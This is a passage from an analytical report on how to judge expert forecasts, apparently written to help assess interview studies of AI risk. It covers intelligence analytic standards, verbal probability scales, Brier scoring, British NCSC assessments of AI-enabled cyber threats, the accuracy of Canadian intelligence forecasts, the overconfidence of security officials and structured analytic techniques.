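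Assessors find it hard to keep the letter and number grades separate. In a 1968 US Army study, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that the two usually matched (A with 1, B with 2, and so on). A second grade that mostly repeats the first adds little. A sentence explaining how the interviewee knows something is probably more useful than either grade.

### Whether reviewers agree about quality

ODNI and the agencies use the standards to score finished reports, but scores mean little if they depend on who does the scoring. In *Better Together* (2019), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested whether they do. Fifteen raters used a rubric based on Directive 203 to judge the reasoning in 64 reports, each answering a hypothetical intelligence problem. The raters had been trained and had practised applying the rubric consistently.

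Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between reports and not from differences between raters. It was poor for individual raters but good to excellent for group averages. Averaging helps because raters' personal leanings partly cancel out. If a single rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

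kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For an illustrative r of 0.4, the reliability of the average rating is 0.67 with three raters and 0.91 with fifteen. Marcoci and colleagues recommended at least three raters per report, and expected real intelligence problems to be harder to score than the ones they used. A sponsor who asks one reviewer whether an AI risk report is rigorous should therefore expect a rather different answer from another reviewer.

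In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2019), Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman identify three assumptions behind the directive: that reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. In their experiments, they found problems with the first assumption, and the other two could fail even if reviewers agreed perfectly. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), van Gelder asks similar questions about the scale that ODNI's evaluators use, including whether they should calculate an overall score. If they added up the marks, a good chart could compensate for weak sources.

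Unreliable scoring matters more when analysis is politically disputed. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports for failing tradecraft standards and not being independent of political considerations. A presidential advisory board had selected them from hundreds written over a decade, and an internal review then agreed. The CIA released redacted versions of three, on extremism among white women, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. The announcement gave no scores by standard, and the internal review started from the board's selection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two blind reviews would have been. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that analysts are learning from firings and the loss of security clearances that their jobs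 depend on silence. If that is right, the standards can't do much for objectivity, because they depend on analysts being willing to write down unwelcome judgements.

### Compliance and accuracy

The standards can be justified without showing that they improve forecasts. When a report states its main assumption, readers can notice if that assumption fails, and when it says that a finding depends on a single source, they can discount the finding. Including dates and probabilities also allows the forecasts to be scored later against what happened.

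Sceptics reply that a report can meet every formal requirement and still be wrong. An analyst can describe poor sources accurately, mention an alternative only to dismiss it, and attach "likely" to an event that almost never happens. Compliance may even make the report more persuasive than it deserves to be. *Better Together* left open whether reports that score well against Directive 203 contain more accurate predictions. To test the sceptics' objection, researchers would need to score many old reports without knowing what happened next, then compare the scores with the outcomes.

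Until someone does this, compliance is best treated as evidence only that readers can check a report. That is still useful when comparing two interview studies, because readers can't find the errors in a study that doesn't disclose its sources and probabilities.

### What readers take the words to mean

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described the problem with probability words in a 1964 essay. In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65 per cent. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

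A yardstick defines what the writer means by each term, but readers may still interpret the terms differently. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements containing terms from the American yardstick and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. On average, 32 per cent of interpretations matched ODNI's ranges when readers had no guide, compared with 66 per cent when the range appeared in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Neither a link to the full table nor a pop-up that appeared under the cursor substantially improved the match.

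Readers also tend to err towards 50 per cent. In a study by David Budescu and colleagues across 24 countries, people generally read "very likely" in reports by the UN's climate panel as less likely than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" as more likely. Putting numbers next to the words reduced the errors in this study too. Both studies tested members of the public, and officials who read intelligence every week may do better. However, Kent's colleagues were professionals, and they disagreed about a sentence they had written themselves.

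### What rounding into words costs

Even a reader who has memorized the yardstick loses some information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured the loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, rounded them as if the forecasters had been limited to verbal categories, and compared the scores before and after. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including when the categories were those recommended to American analysts, and the most skilled forecasters lost the most accuracy. Short deadlines, very high or low probabilities and the choice of scoring rule did not explain the result.

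The arithmetic of the Brier score shows why. If the true probability of an event is p and a reader hears q, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is unavoidable, and rounding adds the second. Suppose an analyst thinks an event has a 58 per cent chance and writes "likely", and the reader assumes the middle of the American range, 67.5 per cent. The expected score rises from 0.244 to 0.253, which is 4 per cent worse. If the analyst thinks the chance is 94 per cent and writes "very likely", and the reader assumes 87.5 per cent, the score rises from 0.056 to 0.061, which is about 7 per cent worse. Skilled forecasters can justify more probabilities near 0 and 100 per cent, where the unavoidable term is small and rounding therefore worsens the score by a larger percentage.

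These losses are modest, and for many decisions the difference between 58 and 67 per cent doesn't matter. But for rare disasters, the Brier score understates how much the imprecision matters. Events with chances of 1 and 5 per cent both count as "almost no chance", and confusing them adds only 0.0016 to the expected score. Yet if the event would kill a million people, a 1 per cent chance means 10,000 expected deaths and a 5 per cent chance means 50,000. Many of the AI risks that worry governments most are of this kind.

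Giving a range or stating low confidence addresses the objection analysts sometimes make that numbers suggest false precision. The word "likely" also stands for a range, but readers have to look it up. A Canadian intelligence unit used numerical forecasts for years, so they are workable in practice.

### Two British assessments of AI and hacking

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has applied a probability yardstick to frontier AI in two assessments, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). Both combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work, open sources and expert input. They address questions common in interview studies, although neither is an interview study itself. The NCSC also had better access to information than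 most research teams.

By the American standards, the 2024 assessment has one clear strength. It states its main assumption, that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur during the period, and explains that such a breakthrough could change its conclusions about malware and unknown software flaws. But neither assessment's public text cites sources for its judgements or gives confidence levels. In 2024 NCSC expected AI to help attackers primarily with social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). In 2025 it thought the most significant development would come from finding and exploiting flaws in software. NCSC described the 2025 assessment as building on the first but did not explain this change in emphasis.

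The table sets five of the judgements against events up to early December 2026.

| Judgement | Made | UK range | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years | January 2024 | 95–100% | Too vague to score |
| More advanced uses of AI will be realised before 2025 | January 2024 | 25–35% | Probably did not happen, but "advanced" is loose |
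| AI will further shorten the time between disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | May 2025 | 95–100% | Scorable in principle, with agreed data |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed "to 2027" | May 2025 | 25–35% | Depends on the definition |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | May 2025 | 40–50% | Too vague to score |

NCSC's most prominent judgement of 2024 was that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". This is hard to test because NCSC gave no starting figure, size of increase or way to separate AI's contribution from other causes. NCSC suggested that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. But attacks can also increase because of a war, or seem to increase because defenders detect more of them. Computer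 Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports NCSC's count for early 2026, but that count alone doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI or what they would have done without it.

Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a law firm's summary of a joint statement in June by agencies from five allied countries, offers more direct evidence that AI helps attackers. It reports that AI has already made intrusions more efficient. Britain is one of the five, so this is not fully independent confirmation of the NCSC's judgement. The judgement was probably right, but few specialists would have disputed it in 2024, so it shows little foresight.

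NCSC made a riskier forecast when it wrote, "More advanced uses are unlikely to be realised before 2025." OpenAI reported in October 2024 that hackers were experimenting with its models but that it had seen no meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to create new malware. This fits NCSC's judgement, though OpenAI sees only its own users. If we take the middle of the British range for "unlikely", 30 per cent, and accept that the advanced uses didn't arrive before 2025, NCSC's Brier score is 0.09.

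### The judgement on fully automated attacks

The most useful forecast in the 2025 assessment concerns advanced, fully automated cyber attacks. NCSC judged their development "unlikely to 2027" and expected that skilled people would have to remain involved. This forecast is relevant to organisations deciding how fast their defences must react, and it is specific enough to check against later events.

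The forecast had its first serious test within months. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The forecast was still correct on a strict reading, because people chose the targets and approved the main steps. But anyone who had taken "unlikely" to mean "a long way off" would have been badly prepared.

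KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports a further result from 1 December 2026, in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The test was a simulated network, or cyber range, in which the institute had not planted a flaw for the models to find. NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and published its response as *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

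Whether the forecast has failed depends on three things that NCSC left undefined. "Development" could mean that someone has built a system able to carry out such an attack, in which case the result on the range comes close, or that someone has used one against a real victim. An attack might also count only if someone ordered it. An AI agent that broke into a real company's network during a badly isolated test would have acted automatically from start to finish, though nobody had told it to attack that company. And "to 2027" could mean the start of 2027 or the end, a year later, in a field where a few months matter. The 30 per cent forecast would score 0.49 if judges decided that the event had happened and 0.09 if they decided that it had not. The wording would then have affected the score more than any plausible difference between two careful analysts' probabilities.

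NCSC also warned in 2025 that "Technical surprise is likely." The warning was honest and turned out to be good advice, but it protects NCSC from criticism whatever happens. A list of surprises to watch for, with a date and probability for each, would have been more informative.

### Safe judgements and shifting words

Some of the other judgements are hard to fault because few readers would doubt them. The NCSC used "almost certainly" in five of its six key judgements of 2025. One was that a divide would open between systems that keep up with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that don't. Forecasts like this can produce an excellent Brier score, but they don't show which risks deserve funding.

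The fifth judgement in the table has the opposite problem. NCSC saw a "realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced threat actors", assuming "a lag, or no change" in defences. It did not say how long the lag would be or how much more vulnerable the systems would become, so two honest judges could disagree about whether the forecast came true. And because "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 per cent, even a clear outcome would hardly count for or against the forecaster.

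The probability terms also change between documents. A May 2025 assessment said AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from NCSC's annual review for 2026, says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. On the yardstick, that is a drop from at least 95 per cent to between 80 and 90, although evidence of attackers using AI had accumulated in the meantime. The two claims differ slightly, so the underlying judgement may not have changed. The seventh American standard is meant to save readers from having to guess whether it has.

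Probability words often disappear when others repeat a finding. In 2024 NCSC assessed that better access for less skilled hackers would "likely contribute" to the global ransomware threat (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). "Likely" means 55 to 75 per cent on the yardstick. In its press release, NCSC wrote that AI was "expected to increase" the threat, a phrase that isn't on the yardstick. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Set to Supercharge Ransomware Threat, Says NCSC* then combined two judgements, reporting that AI would "almost certainly" drive an increase in attacks, "especially ransomware", which made the ransomware claim look at least 95 per cent likely.

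In 2026, some accounts of an NCSC assessment again left out its probability word. NCSC assessed that attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI. Computer Weekly reported that hackers "will" do so. In November, the headline of the agency's own announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), described Britain as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The Associated Press report carried by ABC News as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) has "will" in the headline and "will likely" in the first sentence. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, kept "likely" in the headline. On the British yardstick, "likely" leaves a 25 to 45 per cent chance that the attacks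 don't come by then, which the other headlines omit.

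## How accurate intelligence forecasts and officials' quick judgements have been

Most intelligence agencies keep no record of how often their forecasts come true. One Canadian unit did, and in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) found its analysts accurate but slightly too cautious. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed nearly 2,000 military officers and civilian security officials and found that they were generally overconfident, and that most would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

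The Canadian analysts wrote their forecasts as part of longer research, and managers checked them, whereas the officials answered a list of survey questions quickly and alone. An expert who gives a probability in an interview is usually in a position much closer to that of the officials.

### Six years of Canadian forecasts

Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes reports on foreign affairs for senior government officials. Alan Barnes, who ran its Middle East and Africa division, had analysts attach probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, so that "very unlikely" meant 10 per cent and "almost certain" meant 90 per cent, but the finished reports contained only the words. Barnes and David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, then compared the probabilities with what happened.

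One study scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 intelligence analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. In one forecast, an analyst gave a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. The forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Mandel explains in Policy Options that this figure excludes a few forecasts of exactly 50 per cent. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, compared with the 0.25 that answering 50 per cent every time would have scored.

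To find out how much of that score reflected skill and how much reflected predictable events, Mandel and Barnes put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group and calculated the three components of the Brier score:

Uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Discrimination = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − b)²

Calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

Here b is the share of all the events that happened, N is the number of forecasts, and nₖ is the number in group k. The forecasters gave the events in that group a probability of pₖ, and oₖ is the share of those events that happened.

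Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 per cent probability to ten events, one of which happens, and 75 per cent to ten others, nine of which happen. Half of all the events happened, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The shares that happened in the two groups, 0.1 and 0.9, each differ from the overall share by 0.4, so discrimination is 0.4² = 0.16. Each stated probability differs from its group's share by 0.15, so calibration error is 0.15² = 0.0225. The Brier score is uncertainty minus discrimination plus calibration error, or 0.25 − 0.16 + 0.0225 = 0.1125.

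This forecaster is underconfident, because events with a stated chance of 75 per cent happened 90 per cent of the time. Changing every 75 per cent forecast to 90 and every 25 per cent forecast to 10 would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.09. Discrimination would stay the same, because the forecaster would still sort the events into the same two groups.

For the Canadian forecasts, the sum is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that either about 60 per cent or about 40 per cent of the events happened. Someone who knew only that percentage could have scored 0.240 by forecasting it for every event. The analysts did far better, almost entirely through discrimination, which at 0.182 was 76 per cent of its maximum. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

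### Correcting the underconfidence

The Canadian analysts' small calibration error came mainly from underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes tested whether a formula could remove it after the event by moving each forecast away from 50 per cent:

t = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The original forecast is p, the corrected one is t, and a sets the strength of the correction. The researchers tried values of a from 1 to 3, and 2.2 worked best.

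The formula is easier to work by hand with odds, because it raises them to the power a. A forecast of 75 per cent means odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives odds of 11.2 to 1, or 92 per cent. The nearest point on the unit's nine-point scale was 90 per cent, so a manager would change 75 to 90. The same method changes 60 to 75, 40 to 25 and 25 to 10.

The exact formula reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the share of events that happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2, and the nine-point scale reduced it to 4.6. The overall Brier score would improve only from 0.074 to about 0.060, because calibration error had been a small part of it.

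The correction has a serious drawback for anyone concerned with rare disasters, because on the nine-point scale it turns 10 per cent into zero and 90 per cent into 100. A minister could no longer tell a small chance of war from none. Mandel and Barnes also chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement, which tends to make a correction look better than it is. They advise other organisations to study their own records before making their forecasts more extreme. The formula would have made the bad forecasts by officials in Friedman's surveys much worse.

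### The later Canadian studies

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. The 2,013 that could be translated into numbers again showed very good calibration and discrimination, with some underconfidence. The other 1,609 were too vague to translate, but even if each is counted as a forecast of 50 per cent, the whole set was still much more accurate than various kinds of guessing.

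Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this research and reached the same conclusion about accuracy, whether or not the analysts had used numbers. They also found that accuracy drops substantially when readers rely on their own interpretation of the probability words. The officials who received the Canadian reports saw only the words, so their understanding was probably less accurate than a score of 0.074 suggests.

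### Testing the Canadian result

Mandel and Barnes left out many forecasts. They began with 2,315 unconditional ones and set aside 372 because the analysts had used words like "could" or "might" and given no number. Of the 1,943 that remained, 381 had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was too imprecise. If vague forecasts also tend to be less accurate, leaving them out would make the analysts look more accurate than they were.

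To check this, they scored ambiguous outcomes as partly true (0.75), partly false (0.25) or unknown (0.5), and the average Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. In a similar check, they treated the unquantified forecasts as 50 per cent, and the average was 0.097. The first check reduces the penalty for confident mistakes. An analyst who gave a 90 per cent chance to an event that probably didn't happen scores 0.42 instead of 0.81.

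The result holds even under a harsher assumption. If all 381 ambiguous forecasts had scored 0.25, the same as answering 50 per cent every time, the overall average would have been 0.109. For the overall average to reach 0.25, the ambiguous forecasts would have had to average 0.95, which means nearly all of them would have had to be confidently wrong.

Two experts from outside the division judged whether the forecast events had happened. They judged separate sets of forecasts, except for 50 that both judged, and they agreed on 90 per cent of those. Random errors in their judgements would make good forecasters look less accurate, so errors could have produced the result only if they tended to favour the forecasts. Barnes had a stake in the division's reputation because he had run it, but he did not judge the outcomes.

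A more serious worry is that the questions may have been easy. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires a forecast to be both nearly certain and correct. They compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, instead of St Louis, where it often does. Experts did rate 55 per cent of the Canadian questions as "harder", but only after the events, when outcomes tend to look more obvious than they were. It is also unclear what the questions were harder than.

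The objection has limited force. If just over half of the forecasts averaged about 0.005, the rest must have averaged about 0.15. That second group is a deliberately unflattering selection because it contains every miss, yet its average is still much better than 0.25.

In the 2017 study, Mandel and Barnes tried to test the objection that easy questions explained the analysts' success. They found that the reports' key judgements were as accurate as other forecasts, and that forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent discriminated less well than more moderate ones. If the objection were right, one would expect the near-certain forecasts to have done best. However, both tests use the analysts' own choices as a guide to difficulty. Giving the same questions to well-informed outsiders at the same time and comparing the scores would be more convincing.

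### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock's research on political experts, published as a book in 2005, is the best-known reason for doubting expert forecasts. His experts did better than undergraduates but worse than good statistical models. The best experts' forecasts accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Tetlock's experts were also overconfident, and experience did not improve their forecasts.

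Tetlock and Mellers think the political experts and the Canadian analysts worked under conditions too different for a safe comparison. Many of the experts' forecasts looked five years ahead or more, while 96 per cent of the Canadian ones covered less than a year. Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, whereas the analysts had to defend their forecasts to their managers. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government, the best teams of volunteers matched the Canadian Brier scores over similar periods. Scores that good therefore can't require secret information, though the tournament's questions may have been easier or harder than the Canadian ones.

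Tetlock also found that his experts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what actually happened than they had been, as cited in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010). An expert who had given an event a 60 per cent chance would, if it happened, later recall having said 70 or more. For interviewers asking whether someone saw a development coming, a dated document is therefore better evidence than the person's recollection.

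### American reports and a disputed prediction market

American records are more mixed. Lehner and colleagues, who had expected analysts to overrate their own accuracy, studied ten published assessments, including the declassified key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates. They asked several readers what probability each forecast implied, and other experts, who had not seen the forecasts, judged whether the events had happened. Overall, the assessments were slightly overconfident, by about ten percentage points. Of the 34 events that readers rated about 80 per cent likely, 28 happened, as did 7 of the 15 rated about 60 per cent likely. The 144 events are too few for firm conclusions about any one probability level.

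Friedman also summarises Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation from National Intelligence Estimates. The early judgements were quite overconfident, and later ones were better. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was therefore not the only overconfident one on that subject.

Another American comparison, which led to a dispute, tested a prediction market against intelligence reports. In such a market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. US agencies ran one on a classified network, using points instead of money. Two researchers drew 99 questions from intelligence reports and put them to the market. The reports gave no numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability that each implied. On average, the market was 11 percentage points closer to the truth than these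 estimates, and the researchers concluded that it had been more accurate than the reports.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The five readers had also given their own forecasts, before and after reading the reports. The market's Brier score was 0.188, practically the same as the 0.194 for the readers' own forecasts before reading. Their estimates of what the reports implied scored worse, at 0.252, and had a correlation of 0.52 with their own opinions. Mandel argued that the researchers had in effect compared the market with five analysts, whose attempts to extract a number from a long report had added noise.

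The researchers replied that two forecasts of the same event will resemble each other even if neither influences the other. They compared each reader's opinions with other readers' estimates and found an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same person. On this evidence, the readers' opinions did influence their estimates, but less than Mandel's figure implies. The researchers also argued that a report's accuracy depends on how its readers interpret it, regardless of what its writers meant.

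Mandel is right that the study does not show that the market was better than the analysts who wrote the reports. But the researchers' second argument matters to anyone who commissions an assessment. On 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, readers of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points about the probability it implied. Even if the analysts had good forecasts in mind, they failed to communicate them on those questions.

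### Officials who answered quickly and alone

Friedman surveyed 1,894 people at four colleges that train security officials: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three-quarters were serving military personnel and the rest were civilians. They came from more than forty countries and took part in 19 sessions between 2015 and 2023. In most sessions, over 90 per cent of those invited participated, so the results don't just reflect the people most willing to take surveys.

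Each person judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, which produced 63,130 judgements. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The table shows how often the statements were true at several levels of confidence.

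| What officials answered | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 95% | 62% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 10% | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

When officials gave a probability of 0 or 100 per cent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of the officials scored worse than 0.25. They tended to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. For example, answering 90 per cent for statements that are true 57 per cent of the time gives an average score of 0.354, whereas answering 57 per cent gives 0.245.

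The officials' professional background seems to have done little to prevent overconfidence. Friedman gave one of the surveys to 775 people recruited online, who were about as overconfident as the officials. In both groups, statements that people rated 80 per cent likely to be true were true 55 per cent of the time. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, which won the US government's forecasting tournament, did much better. Their 80 per cent forecasts came true 75 per cent of the time, although they answered different questions and could spend longer on them.

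The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they read. Friedman tested this with pairs of opposite statements. For one pair, he asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to about 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. An interviewer who asks only how likely AI is to cause a particular harm may therefore hear a higher figure than one who also asks how likely it is not to.

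Before some of the surveys, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen participants a short text explaining that earlier groups had been overconfident, with a chart of their results. They spent about two minutes on it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 participants who didn't see the text. Nearly all the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Even so, those who saw the text would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question. Each participant took only one survey, so the study couldn't measure how long the effect lasts.

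Friedman acknowledges that these are intuitions, and that officials put more effort into real decisions. People also look more overconfident when a survey includes many facts that would surprise them. But the overconfidence appeared in all 19 groups and in almost any subset of more than 250 questions, and it was somewhat worse for the forecasts than for the factual statements.

### British experts at the start of the pandemic

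Many of Friedman's questions lay outside the officials' own specialities. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, tested experts on a subject close to their own work. In April 2020 they surveyed 140 British experts, mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public. Everyone gave a best estimate for each of four quantities at the end of the year, and a range that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the answer.

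| Quantity at the end of 2020 | Experts' median estimate | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

The experts were overconfident. If they had been well calibrated, their ranges would have captured three of the four outcomes on average, but they captured 1.8. Their estimates were still much more accurate than those of the public, including the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

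The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat. Participants gave a single best estimate before their range, which tends to keep the range too close to that estimate. The four answers are also related, so someone who misjudged the scale of the pandemic could miss several at once. The last three outcomes are also estimates. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, so these experts may not resemble the scientists who advised ministers.

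Expert forecasts can be wrong even over short periods. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey of 18 American disease modellers in mid-March 2020, whose combined forecast gave an 80 per cent chance that the United States would have between 10,500 and 81,500 reported cases by 29 March. The actual number was 139,061. The modellers were forecasting less than two weeks ahead, though the epidemic was growing extremely fast.

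### What could explain the gap

The Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials answered different questions, so the reasons for the gap between them have to be inferred from less direct comparisons. The table compares both groups' working conditions with those in the COVID-19 survey and in a typical interview about AI risk.

| | Canadian reports | Officials' survey | COVID-19 survey | AI risk interview |
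|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | Analysts and managers | Researcher | Researchers | Researchers |
| Preparation | Work on a full report | Little | Little | Usually little |
| Review of the answer | Manager, often colleagues | None | None | Rarely any |
| Period covered | Mostly under a year | Mostly current facts | About nine months | Often several years |
| Cost of being wrong | Professional reputation | Very low | Very low | Low, especially if anonymous |
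| Calibration | Underconfident | Overconfident | Overconfident | Seldom measured |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. Analysts writing a report can leave out events they have nothing useful to say about, while survey respondents have to give a number for every question. In the American study, researchers turned passages from reports into questions with precise dates and thresholds. The market scored 0.188 on these questions and the readers 0.252, far worse than the Canadian 0.074, although the participants were also intelligence professionals working on intelligence topics.

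Professional caution can explain why the Canadian analysts were underconfident. People are normally most overconfident about hard questions, but these analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy-makers, as one would expect if they feared being blamed for mistakes. However, caution can't explain why they were so good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Analysts who were only being cautious would have given probabilities close to 50 per cent, and few of the Canadians did.

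Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, offer a partial test of whether underconfidence comes from fear of blame. They asked 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who had no manager to answer to in the study, about the populations of cities, and expected them to be overconfident. Before any training, the analysts were overconfident when giving ranges but underconfident when judging whether statements were true or false. So fear of blame is not the only source of underconfidence, and the form of a question can reverse the bias even within one group. The COVID-19 experts' narrow ranges therefore may not show how they would have answered yes-or-no questions.

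Review by managers and colleagues is a plausible cause of the Canadians' accuracy, since others can catch errors before a forecast is issued, but none of these studies isolates its effect. The 2002 estimate on Iraq shows that review fails when the reviewers share the writer's assumption. The effect of extra time is just as hard to isolate, because the analysts who had more time also had reviewers, better information and more control over the questions.

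### Which setting an interview resembles

An interview that collects probabilities about AI risk is most like the COVID-19 survey. In both, specialists answer researchers' questions about a new and fast-moving subject with little preparation, and they lose almost nothing if they are wrong. Interviewees have some advantages over people filling in a form, because they can explain their reasoning, decline to answer or ask what a question means, and a good interviewer can press them on a doubtful claim. But interviewees often have to forecast much further ahead, as Tetlock's experts did. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' question about AI operating outside human control covered ten years.

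Researchers who recruit mainly well-known experts may be selecting for overconfidence. Recchia and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that the experts who appeared most in the media and advised policy-makers most often tended to be the most overconfident. The researchers' colleagues often review the finished study, but they usually see only the written record and can't check the intuition behind an interviewee's number.

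These results apply much less to first-hand accounts than to numerical estimates and words like "likely". A security engineer describing an incident she handled last month isn't making a forecast. Experts' rankings also deserve more trust than their probabilities, since both the officials and the COVID-19 experts had real knowledge that their overconfidence partly hid.

Friedman advises readers to treat events that officials call likely as having a probability closer to 60 per cent than 90, and events they call unlikely as closer to 40 than 10. This is sensible for questions like those in the surveys, where a good share of the statements turned out to be true at every level of confidence in the table. It would work poorly for rare catastrophes. If an expert puts the chance of an AI-caused disaster next year at 1 per cent, overconfidence is no reason to raise it towards 40. A reader should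 move an overconfident forecast towards the rate at which similar events happen, but there is no agreed rate for the most serious AI risks.

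## Experiments on structured analytic techniques

A structured analytic technique is a written step-by-step procedure meant to expose assumptions and alternatives in an analyst's reasoning. After the intelligence failure over Iraq, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use such techniques. Agencies in other countries adopted them too, mostly without testing whether they worked. Researchers have since tested the best-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in a handful of small experiments and found little sign that it makes analysts more accurate. In an experiment with British analysts, applying simple arithmetic to their estimates afterwards helped far more. The evidence for brainstorming and devil's advocacy is somewhat better.

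### The case for the techniques

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and later wrote a standard manual on structured techniques with Randolph Pherson. They start from the idea that people tend to settle on the first plausible explanation and then notice mainly what supports it. A written procedure slows analysts down before they settle. It also lets colleagues see which assumptions and evidence a conclusion depends on. Dissent becomes easier to discuss, because a junior analyst can question one entry in a table without telling a senior colleague that the whole judgement is wrong.

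In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends the technique particularly for controversial issues, where analysts may want to leave "an audit trail" of what they considered. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson similarly argues to soldiers that structured techniques force analysts to articulate their reasoning and examine other explanations.

The Iraq estimate illustrates the appeal of structured analytic techniques. Requiring analysts to list the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons could have helped, if they had taken it seriously.

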